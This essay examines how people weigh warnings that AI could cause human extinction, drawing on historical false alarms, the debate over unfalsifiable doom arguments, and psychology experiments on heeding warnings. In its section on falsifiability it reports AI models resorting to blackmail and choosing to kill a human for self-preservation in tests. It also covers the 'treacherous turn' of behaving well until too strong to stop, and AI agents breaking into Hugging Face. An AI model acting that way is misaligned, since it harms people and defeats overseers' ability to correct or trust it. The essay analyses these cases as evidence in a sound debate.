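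The origin of a belief is evidence against it when the same process would have produced it whatever the facts were. If an engineer became afraid of AI at fifteen because of a film, and nothing he has learned since has affected his estimate, others can learn almost nothing about the risk from his fear. Christiano's change of mind suggests that his view at least responds to something. Wiener reached his version of the warning by thinking about how learning machines work.

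A link with science fiction is even weaker evidence. Johnson retells an Arthur C. Clarke story from the 1960s in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious and humanity dies out. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, later named the story as an inspiration. The same story is therefore linked to a successful technology and to a disaster that hasn't happened.

Johnson notes that some Christians who expect the end times take a grim satisfaction in signs that the end is near, because they believe they are on the side of the power that will bring it about. He suspects that some people in AI feel the same. Others have a strong motive to disbelieve in a danger that would be frightening to think about and expensive to prevent. Unless we know which motive is stronger, neither is a reason to raise or lower a risk estimate.

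The comparison with religion applies at least as well to optimists. Geraci mainly studied people who looked forward to the change. Cegłowski lists four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal, hopes not shared by those who expect it to kill everyone. A reader who rejects Hubinger's 10% estimate because it sounds like the Last Judgment should be just as wary of promises that AI will end disease and make everyone rich.

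### What builders know about societies

Marcus's complaint that most of the pessimists in the labs know little about the fields from which they expect disaster is not new. Cegłowski quotes Joi Ito, then the head of the MIT Media Lab, who worried that the young men building AI were "more comfortable talking to computers than to human beings". In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in April 2026, Ben Landau-Taylor also doubts surveys of researchers. He sees no reason to think that collecting many of their guesses about superintelligence, as Katja Grace has done, helps predict when it will arrive, and he cites work by the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock in support.

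The complaint is correct about part of the claim. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that AI will far exceed human ability within twenty years at 50%, and the chance that its goals will then differ dangerously from what its makers intended at 40%. Both questions are partly technical, and multiplying the two estimates gives 20%. For a catastrophe to follow, the AI must also gain enough power to do great harm, and governments, companies and other AI systems must fail to stop it. If the engineer puts the chance that both of these happen at 50%, her overall estimate is 10%.

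She has no special knowledge of the last step, so a listener could keep her first two figures and ask people who study governments, armies and infrastructure for the third. If they said 5%, the total would fall to 1%. If they said 90%, it would rise to 18%. Her lack of expertise is therefore a reason to look for a better figure, which could be higher or lower than hers. A critic who treats it as a reason to set the figure to zero is claiming to know that the last step won't happen.

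Optimistic engineers need the same knowledge of society and mostly lack it too. Ito went on to say that optimists think a general AI would save them from having to deal with politics and society. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whom Schneier on Security cites, expects that people will see any existential danger coming and have time to change course. His prediction depends on how quickly institutions notice a problem and agree on what to do, and building robots is no better preparation for judging that than work on pretraining was for Coxon's prediction.

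The argument about competence justifies giving less weight to the social and political part of anyone's estimate, but not to testimony about things the speaker has seen, such as how fast the models improve or whether anyone knows how to control their goals. Outsiders depend on the engineers for that information.

### Apocalypses that did not come

Landau-Taylor argues mainly from history. He finds almost no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation, and an unbroken series of such fears since. "It seems the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", he writes. In the 1930s people expected bombing to destroy civilisation, and the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Later fears were of permanent fallout from cobalt bombs, mass starvation in the 1970s,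 the exhaustion of metals and fuel, pollution, nuclear winter, and a planet too hot to live on.

He also describes how the stories spread. Intellectuals first work out what would happen if some trend reached its extreme, usually with sound reasoning. Some of them then make looser assumptions and vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat these descriptions without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest, though no one has refuted the original argument.

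Scott Alexander answers a cruder version of this argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. People keep telling him that past worries about coffee or overpopulation came to nothing, so worries about AI will too. He replies that one can just as easily list dangers that people worried about too little until they had done great harm, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. Anyone who looks for failed warnings will find some, however common successful ones are. To use them as evidence, a person would have to show that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has. Studies of other technologies have since tried to measure this.

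Even the coffee example is doubtful. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. In an October 2025 reply, *The doomers were right*, Algon33 collects the usual examples, including Socrates's fear that books would weaken memory, and notes that LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee.

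Alexander admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story proves as little about AI as the one about coffee. It shows only what everyone already accepted, that experts can be wrong when they say something is impossible.

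Alexander and Landau-Taylor draw opposite conclusions from the Second World War. Alexander counts it among the prophecies of mass death that came true. Landau-Taylor counts it as a failed prophecy, because it killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and civilisation recovered. Both are right, because people had predicted that bombers would destroy cities, which happened, and that this would end civilisation, which did not. This is a reason to give more credit to the claim that AI will do great harm than to the claim that it will kill everyone, even when the same person makes both.

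If a warning of extinction came true, nobody would survive to record it. Suppose people on each of a thousand planets invented five dangerous technologies, each with a 20% chance of killing everyone. About 328 planets would survive all five, and each would have a record of five extinction warnings that came to nothing. If the chance were only 1% each time, about 951 planets would survive, with the same record. Historians on the more dangerous planets would therefore seem to have as much reason to dismiss a sixth warning as historians on the safer ones.

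The record of survival is still some evidence of safety. An inhabitant who doesn't know which group her planet belongs to can reason that 951 of the 1,279 surviving planets are in the safer one, so the chance that hers is too is about 74% instead of 50%. Philosophers disagree about whether people on a single planet may reason like this, since they could not have found themselves on a dead one. Either way, having survived so far is not nearly enough to show that the next technology is safe.

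This reply doesn't explain away failed predictions of smaller disasters. Most of humanity would have survived the famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s in *The Population Bomb*. Most of the items on Landau-Taylor's list are like this, so they count as real failures. Survivors would also notice near misses. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, history should include several that killed a tenth of humanity, and it doesn't.

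People acted on some of the warnings in the list, which helped prevent the harm, so those warnings may have been correct. Landau-Taylor, for example, says that industry solved the problem of pollution, but he adds that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s.

Cegłowski's talk opens with an example of a better way to treat a prediction of extinction. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and concluded that the test was safe enough. Cegłowski told his audience that the physicists must have been right, because everyone was still there to hear him talk. But the audience would also have been there if the physicists had skipped the calculation and been lucky. The physicists had good reason to be confident because they understood the nuclear reactions involved, and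 nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

The history of failed warnings justifies starting with a low estimate of the risk. Landau-Taylor uses it this way, since he says each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits. He notes that optimistic AI specialists have also been wrong, having several times believed they were close to building a general intelligence before the field entered an "AI winter". That record counts against anyone who expects such a machine soon, whether they think it will be beneficial or catastrophic.

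### Whether anything could refute the claim

Landau-Taylor wants the warnings judged on their technical merits, but one objection is that they have none. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* criticizes the 2023 open letter for raising frightening questions without giving evidence. In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, the essayist deBoer argues that the scenario depends on an event we have no reason to think is possible.

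Cegłowski questions how greater intelligence would let an AI control people. Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than his cat, but he could not have talked it into its carrier if it didn't want to go. An AI on a server would also have to rely on talking. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers were cleverer than the emus that were troubling farmers, but failed to wipe out the birds even with machine guns.

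MIRI replies that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers and hire people, so an AI that needed a cat moved could pay someone to do it. People are also easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats. In repeated conflicts the more adaptable side tends to win, as humans have against rats, first with clubs and later with traps, poison and birth control. This account of how an AI could gain influence is plausible. But humans still haven't got rid of rats, and the account doesn't show that an AI could gain enough influence to defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

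Other pessimists have answered the demand for a mechanism with detailed scenarios. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, follows the rise of a superintelligent AI month by month, and whether the AI kills everyone depends on what governments do. Alexander wrote the story, and its team presented it as a forecast based on detailed research. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* attacks the models behind it. When readers took the title as a prediction, the team explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor sees this as the usual retreat, in which caveats protect the team after its story has frightened people.

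His suspicion is reasonable, but the most likely year can be earlier than the median. Adding detail to a scenario also makes it less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, it has only an 11% chance of coming true as told. Its failure would then be little evidence against the general claim, because a catastrophe could happen in some other way. People can still check a scenario's early steps, such as how much of their own research the labs have automated by a given date. Those checks test the scenario's timing, but not its last step, in which the AI kills everyone.

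Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the most careful version of the complaint that the warnings can't be tested. They work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it will help to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that today's training methods give AI systems alien preferences, and that a sufficiently powerful system will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about existing systems, and don't ask to see a murderous superintelligence.

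Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence of that kind in an online appendix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic had made up, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that such cases are rare, and that they suggest human drives instead of alien ones because blackmail and antisemitism are human vices. Yudkowsky and Soares call a model's friendliness weak evidence because the company trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

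Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, had noticed the same pattern in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work. Sceptical theists defend belief in God against the argument that some suffering seems to serve no purpose. They reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so suffering that seems pointless to us may still have a purpose. Bostrom's critics proposed testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it seemed safe. He replied that an intelligent AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he called the treacherous turn. Both the theists and Bostrom argue that we can't rely on how things seem when a mind much greater than ours may be behind them.

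Danaher is sympathetic to Bostrom and wants to repair the argument, and he says that legitimate concerns about AI can easily survive his criticism. Unlike divine purposes, deception by an AI can be investigated. Researchers can set up situations that the AI doesn't recognise as tests, or examine its internal workings. The treacherous turn weakens the evidence from good behaviour under observation, but not the evidence from these methods.

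Still, Barnett and colleagues have found a real fault in how some pessimists reason. If seeing bad behaviour raises an estimate of the danger, not seeing it must lower the estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, thinks there is a one in five chance that the next model will try blackmail in a test, and would raise her estimate to 15% if it did. To be consistent, she must lower it to 8.75% if it doesn't, so that the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 10%. A pessimist who raises her estimate after each scandal but never lowers it after uneventful months will become more and more afraid, even if the evidence as a whole doesn't justify it.

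The critics call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say it most naturally predicts that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever do. If it does predict that, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. The distinction between human and alien drives also matters less than they suggest, since an AI that blackmails people to avoid being switched off is dangerous wherever it learned to do so.

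MIRI admitted in 2017 that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". It also named five beliefs and said that giving up any of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. These included the claims that AI can gain power without becoming kinder, that companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents, and that self-improving AI could double its abilities in closer to weeks than years. Companies now build such agents, as MIRI expected. Nobody has seen AI improve itself at that speed, and steady evidence of slower progress should lower MIRI's estimate.

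Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether people will get a chance to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a gap between an AI too weak to kill everyone and one too strong to stop, and that safety methods must work the first time anyone crosses it. Barnett and colleagues expect no sharp gap. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range while engineers find and fix faults. Neither side can test its view of the last stage in advance, so the optimists' claim is as hard to refute today as the pessimists'.

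The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 happened after Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay. It is good evidence against the view that AI agents would never attack a real company without permission, and it makes the warnings less vague because pessimists can now cite a case. But it provides very little evidence about extinction, since it doesn't show that the agents wanted to harm anyone or that they could have resisted a determined effort to stop them.

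The break-in also fits both theories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to do things their makers never intended. Barnett and colleagues expect systems to resist control in some circumstances and not in others, and they can treat the break-in as a fault that engineers will find and fix. The two sides should disagree about what comes next. If Barnett and colleagues are right, such incidents should become rarer or milder as companies fix the causes, even while the models grow more capable. They should become less confident in gradual correction if each new generation of models gets around the fixes for the last one.

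## Experiments: what makes people heed or ignore a warning

The same argument can succeed or fail depending on who makes it, how it sounds, and whether others in the room look worried. Psychologists have varied these conditions one at a time for more than seventy years, mostly using students and fake or minor dangers. Some of their findings apply to AI much better than others.

### The smoke-filled room

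In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke stream in through a wall vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Others sat with two actors who looked up briefly at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. Only 10% of those students reported it.

Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. According to a textbook page from Central New Mexico Community College, someone reported the smoke in only three of the groups, even after it had filled the room. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ = 0.984). Eight groups is a small sample, but if the true rate were 98%, a result as low as three out of eight would almost never happen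 by chance.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately doubt something but each thinks the others accept it, because they judge one another by outward behaviour. Each student feels uneasy, tries to look calm while checking on the others, and assumes their calm is real. In an essay on fire alarms, Grace (2021) points out that people may suspect a fire but fear looking foolish, or the others' calm may convince them that there isn't one. She thinks the second is closer to what Latané and Darley believed. Only the embarrassed people would still have worries to admit in private, so Coxon's claim that lab insiders privately confess fears they play down in the press fits embarrassment better.

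Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller measured pluralistic ignorance directly in surveys of Princeton undergraduates, published in 1993. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that recreates psychology studies to test whether AI agents can stand in for the participants, summarises three of these surveys, covering 468 students. Students rated how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. They consistently rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. In one survey, which asked 94 students about a ban on beer kegs, those who felt out of step with the others were less inclined to act and more alienated.

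This design suits an AI lab better than the smoke experiment does, because it deals with a lasting attitude among colleagues rather than an emergency that is over in minutes. Someone could ask lab staff to estimate the risk and to guess the average colleague's estimate. If Coxon is right, the guesses should be too low. They could also be too high, since Sun found that worry is respectable in the labs and can help a career there. In that case, the people keeping quiet would be those who think the danger is exaggerated.

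Other people's presence matters less when the danger is obvious. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues in which participants saw a man start to get violent with a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone posing as a participant. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) later combined the research on bystanders and again found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. A risk that experts still argue about is more like the smoke than the large man, so other people's calm should strongly influence how people respond to it. The break-in at Hugging Face made the danger somewhat less ambiguous and should have weakened that influence.

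People can also fail to act because they expect someone else to. In another of the early experiments, participants overheard what seemed to be a person having a seizure. Everyone who believed they were the only listener tried to help, and 85% did so before the seizure ended. When participants believed four others were also listening, only 31% had tried by then. They couldn't see the other listeners, so other people's calm expressions can't have misled them. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed gave a similar reason for not working on alignment, saying it wasn't their problem to address.

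The smoke in Latané and Darley's experiment was harmless, so the students who reported it raised a false alarm. The experiment is good evidence that the presence of other people can suppress a reaction to possible danger, but it is not evidence that those who react are right. A pessimist who compares sceptical colleagues to the students who stayed in their seats is assuming that the danger from AI is real.

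### Waiting for a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means a machine that can match people at all kinds of mental work. Yudkowsky first observes that a ringing alarm is poor evidence of fire. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a real fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence, yet people who would leave at the sound of an alarm hesitate when they see smoke.

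He concludes that an alarm mainly creates common knowledge: everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it too. Once the alarm rings, nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks people who hesitate when they see smoke are unsure how others will judge them, though they believe they are unsure whether there is a fire. He expects no event to do for AGI what the alarm does for fire, so anyone who waits until it is socially acceptable to worry will wait until it is too late. Borrowing an example from Stuart Russell, he argues that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day.

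Grace agrees with about half of the essay but thinks it is wrong about alarms. She found a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, and the participant, surrounded by passive actors, still stayed in the room. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly been unwilling to leave before paying or finishing their meals. She isn't sure how well supported that explanation is. She thinks an alarm may help mostly by giving cautious people an objective reason to give if anyone asks why they got up.

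Grace doubts that people are waiting for an alarm at all. She expects concern to grow in small steps, as evidence builds up and a few brave people risk embarrassment, making it easier for others. The fear of looking scared slows this down but doesn't stop it. So while Yudkowsky wants people to act now on the evidence they have, Grace wants them to correct for a general bias towards looking calm and find ways to reduce it.

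Events since then fit Grace's account better. The lab heads signed the 2023 statement, and other insiders spoke up soon after Coxon did, even though no single event had proved the danger. Yudkowsky could reply that the companies are still building, like students who now talk about the smoke but stay in the room. But embarrassment can't fully explain the failure to stop. Senator Cruz publicly admitted to being scared and still opposed a pause, because of China.

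### What the speaker stands to gain

Listeners also consider why a speaker is giving a warning. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this in 1978 by having students read a speech that accused a company of polluting a river. Some students learned that the speaker had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters. Others learned that he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. The speech was more persuasive when it contradicted what the students expected him to say, because they couldn't attribute it to his own leanings or to a wish to please his audience.

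Listeners disagree about what an engineer has to gain by saying that his own product might kill everyone, so he is often less convincing than this logic predicts. Those who believe that AI companies fear regulation will hear a man arguing against his own interest, while those who share Ng's or Vinsel's suspicion that fear sells AI will hear the sales pitch they expected. Either view of his interests may be wrong. An experimenter could give everyone the same warning from a lab employee, tell half of them that new safety laws would cost his company money, and tell the other half that alarming headlines attract investors. If Eagly and her colleagues were right, the first group should be more worried.

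Their result also helps explain the personal attacks on Coxon. He had lost his shares, so it was hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic, but the thread that portrayed him as a Democratic operative supplied a different motive. Anyone who believed the thread could treat his warning as what an operative would say.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) distinguish a source's expertise from its bias, which arguments about motive often confuse. Expertise is how closely people think the source's reports track what later turns out to be true. Bias is how far too high or too low people expect those reports to be on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased but still useful, because its owner can subtract two kilos, while a stranger's guess at the owner's weight may be unbiased but nearly useless.

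Someone who works at an AI lab may both know the subject and be selling something. But nobody knows how much to adjust such a person's warning for bias, or in which direction. Phuong's pay, for example, could lead her to overstate the risk or to understate it. A listener who can't tell the direction of a bias has reason to be less certain whether the risk is high or low, but not to assume that the speaker exaggerates.

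Distrust of a speaker can also fade faster than the memory of what he said. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles on questions such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible. They attributed each article to either a trusted or a distrusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for the submarine article. At first the trusted sources changed more minds, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Psychologists call a distrusted source's delayed gain in influence the sleeper effect. One hypothesis is that people at first resist the claim because they suspect the source's motives, but later remember it without connecting it to the source.

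If this happens with AI, some people who dismissed Coxon's thread as marketing in September may have become more worried by November without hearing any new argument. Even professionals can confuse who made a claim, as the L.A. Times did when it attributed Hubinger's 10% to Coxon. But Hovland and Weiss chose topics on which most students had no firm opinion. People who have already taken a side on AI and keep hearing that the warnings are marketing have less chance to forget why they rejected them.

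### Experts who share the listener's values

A listener's values can affect whom he regards as an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed Americans an invented scientist's impressive credentials and a sample of his writing. The credentials were always the same, but in some versions he wrote that climate change was a serious risk and in others that the risk was low. Participants then judged whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

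Pacific Standard simplifies the results by reporting them for the political left and right. The study divided participants by values such as individualism and equality.

| The scientist's position | Left: accepted him as an expert | Right: accepted him as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Climate risk is high | 87% | 23% |
| Climate risk is low | 47% | 86% |

Only the scientist's conclusion varied, so differences in training can't explain the results. People who say they defer to the experts may therefore first decide who counts as one. This is easy to do with AI. Hinton and LeCun both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, yet they disagree completely about the risk of extinction. A reader can agree with either and feel he is following a leading authority.

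Some of the effect reflects ordinary reasoning. Someone with good independent reasons to think climate risk is high should trust a scientist less for denying it, just as a patient would trust a doctor less for denying that smoking is harmful. Kahan and colleagues' results can't show how much of the difference comes from such reasoning and how much from wanting to hear agreeable conclusions.

The political half of the finding is harder to apply to AI. Climate change had divided Americans by party for years before the study, whereas both Sanders and Luna demanded action after Coxon's thread. The Trump administration's hostility to the warnings and the campaigns on both sides could still turn AI into a party issue. If that happened, the experiment suggests that large groups of people would regard the other side's scientists as not really scientists.

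Kahan's critics also dispute the prediction that telling the public about a scientific consensus will drive the two sides further apart. They say that studies on climate change have mostly found the opposite. Even if they are right, communicators have less agreement to report on AI. Nearly all climate scientists agree on the cause of the warming, while the AI Impacts surveys found researchers split almost evenly over whether the risk reaches 10%.

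### Harsh critics, jokes and false alarms

For *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), Teresa Amabile asked people to judge book reviewers from excerpts of their published reviews, some favourable and some scathing. Participants found the harsh reviewers more intelligent and more expert, but less likeable.

Negativity can make people on both sides of the argument over AI seem cleverer. A pessimist who finds fatal flaws in every safety plan may seem cleverer than a colleague who thinks the plans will probably work. So may a sceptic who calls pessimists "deluded", as LeCun called Amodei, instead of patiently listing where he agrees with them. Readers impressed by a harsh critique can ask whether they would find the same points as convincing in a friendlier tone. Book reviews are matters of taste, however, and people may be less impressed by negativity where facts could prove the critic wrong.

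In *All Joking Aside* (2007), Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne had students read comic material about social issues. The humour made the students argue back less, but they also treated the message as just a joke with no bearing on their opinions, so it persuaded them no more than a serious version did. Engineers who say "we're all going to die" with a grin may get the same reception. Their friends may not object, and strangers may conclude that they don't mean it. The comparison is limited because the students were reading professional comedians, who are expected to joke, while an engineer can turn serious when asked directly.

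Repeated warnings raise a different problem, because false alarms may lead people to ignore later ones. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, tested this by having participants decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost far more. The experimenters varied how often a computer aid recommended salt on nights that turned out not to freeze. Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, and lowering it slightly made no significant difference. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were also told the probability of freezing.

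Evidence from real tornadoes is divided on whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern states and reported in 2019 that a county's rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. Most residents didn't know the rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The first study counted deaths and injuries, while the second relied on people's own accounts of whether they take shelter, which may not match what they do.

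The finding about probabilities applies best to AI. Hubinger's "above 10%" is more informative than Coxon's "could", and if the world is still here in 2036, that won't prove him wrong, because he thought that outcome more likely. The finding about false alarms applies less well. The people salting roads learned every morning whether the warning had been right, but people who hear a warning of extinction get no such regular feedback. They judge it by other events instead, as Sacks did with the disappointing launch of GPT-5.

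### Reading and hearing the case for AI risk

To test arguments about AI, Field randomly assigned each of the 111 experts in his survey to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which mostly deals with other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the baseline. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale.

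Readers became slightly more concerned after reading the texts, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Field found no significant difference between the alarming texts and the *Wired* article. Readers rated Russell's excerpt as the most convincing. One participant complained that his text had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that the writer drew a trend line and assumed it would continue.

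Field takes the small shifts as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews, and suggests that they may be defensive. His data can't support much of a conclusion either way. Only 87 participants continued after the reading, about 22 for each text. Their answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a comparison of the final answers from two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more, such as the average reader moving from "neutral" to "agree". Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive, but could still have missed a modest effect.

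A short text may also be a weak treatment for people who have met the argument before. Two thirds of the participants already knew at least a little about the alignment problem, and the reading took less than five minutes. Gates's much longer interviews let researchers raise objections and hear replies, and about half of those who answered the follow-up reported a lasting effect. But Gates relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from these two results whether conversation works better than reading. The objections Field's participants wrote down suggest that some of them rejected a text because of its reasoning rather than dismissing it.

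*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a bigger change in a less expert audience. About 180 people gathered at Harvard in March 2026 to hear Nate Soares present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from the moderator, Greg Kestin, for 35 minutes and from the audience for 13. Eighty-nine people answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

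That makes the shift look larger than it was. The average rose by only six percentage points, from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Soares and Kestin, who wrote the paper, calculate that this result is 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their answers than if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. This is strong evidence that the answers rose, but it doesn't show why.

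The survey cannot show why the answers changed, because everyone at the public lecture heard the same talk and no control group of similar people answered the questions twice without hearing it. Some people may have given a higher number the second time because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly wanted one, and anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Others may have thought harder about the question the second time, and would have changed their answers whatever the lecture was about. Forty people who answered before the event didn't answer afterwards, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave or skip the second survey, the remaining answers would look more favourable to Soares. The organisers could have created a control group by randomly assigning people to one of two evenings and sending both groups the second survey after the first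 evening.

The differences within the audience are more informative than the total. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rise was three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Social pressure alone doesn't obviously explain this pattern, though newcomers may be more eager to agree with a speaker.

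The newcomers and the veterans arrived with similar estimates, but by the end of the evening those with less background tended to give higher ones. This suggests that the arguments raise the estimates of people who are new to them, but not that people who already know the arguments are more worried. The newcomers' increase may partly fade as they hear replies. Or the newcomers who chose to spend an evening on a book with that title may have been unusually worried to begin with, which would hide any effect the arguments had already had on the veterans. A survey some months later could help separate these explanations.

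## Other technologies: who worried, and who turned out to be right

Working closely with a technology makes some experts less worried about it and others more. Physicists and engineers have seen less danger in nuclear waste than biologists have, while nanotechnology researchers have worried more than the public about some effects of their own materials. These differences, and the record of which warnings came true, give a rough idea of how much weight AI engineers' fears deserve.

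### Nuclear waste and nanotechnology

Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed five groups in Colorado and New Mexico around 1990 for *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. Both states had large nuclear facilities and long political fights over them. The scientists surveyed came from the American Association for the Advancement of Science's membership lists in physics, chemistry, geology, engineering, biology and medicine. Everyone rated each stage of handling nuclear waste on a five-point scale from "no risk" to "extreme risk". The table gives the share who chose either of the top two answers, "a lot of risk" or "extreme risk".

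| Group | Respondents | Transporting waste | Storing it permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1,098 | 65% | 56% |
| Sierra Club members | 947 | 71% | 69% |
| Business association members | 821 | 37% | 35% |
| State legislators | 98 | 27% | 27% |
| Scientists | 1,011 | 28% | 25% |

The scientists were less than half as likely as the public to see a serious risk. The legislators gave almost the same answers as the scientists, so greater knowledge may not explain the difference. The scientists still thought the subject mattered. When asked how critical it was for the government to reduce the risk from radioactive waste, they gave an average of 7.7 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the public.

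The scientists also disagreed among themselves, which the average doesn't show. In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Barke and Jenkins-Smith analysed the answers of 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same people. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. One explanation is that each group was thinking about the part it understood, such as the thickness of a container's walls for engineers and the effect of a leak on cells for biologists. But the life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who hadn't agreed to them. Knowledge of radiation can't easily explain that, so some of the gap probably reflects a different outlook, which may have drawn them to biology.

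Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government also saw more nuclear risk than those who worked for federal organisations, private research laboratories or as business consultants. People may adopt their employer's views, or choose employers whose work they already approve of. If AI followed the same pattern, company researchers would be less worried than academics. Coxon and Marks describe the opposite inside the labs. If they are right, the labs' employees are worried despite an influence that usually reduces worry, which makes their view somewhat more informative.

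Researchers disagree about how much politics affects such judgments. In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, Rothman and Lichter (1987) proposed that elites' worries about new technologies partly express a wider criticism of American society. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology helped predict the legislators' views of nuclear waste but not the scientists'. These could both be true if, as Paul Slovic argues in his review *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, values influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise. Estimating the chance that AI will kill everyone is well beyond anyone's expertise, so values may influence those estimates too.

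Nobody can yet say which scientists were right about nuclear waste, because a repository has to work for thousands of years. New Mexico's underground repository for waste from weapons production opened in 1999. In 2014 a drum burst there and exposed about twenty workers to low doses of radiation, and the site took no new waste for almost three years. That was more trouble than its designers had promised, but far less than its opponents had feared.

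Researchers in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across, were more concerned than the public about pollution and new health problems. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compares the answers of 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers and 1,015 American adults to identically worded questions. The public was more concerned about the other five dangers on the list, including loss of privacy, loss of jobs and an arms race. According to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007), more than 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about new health problems.

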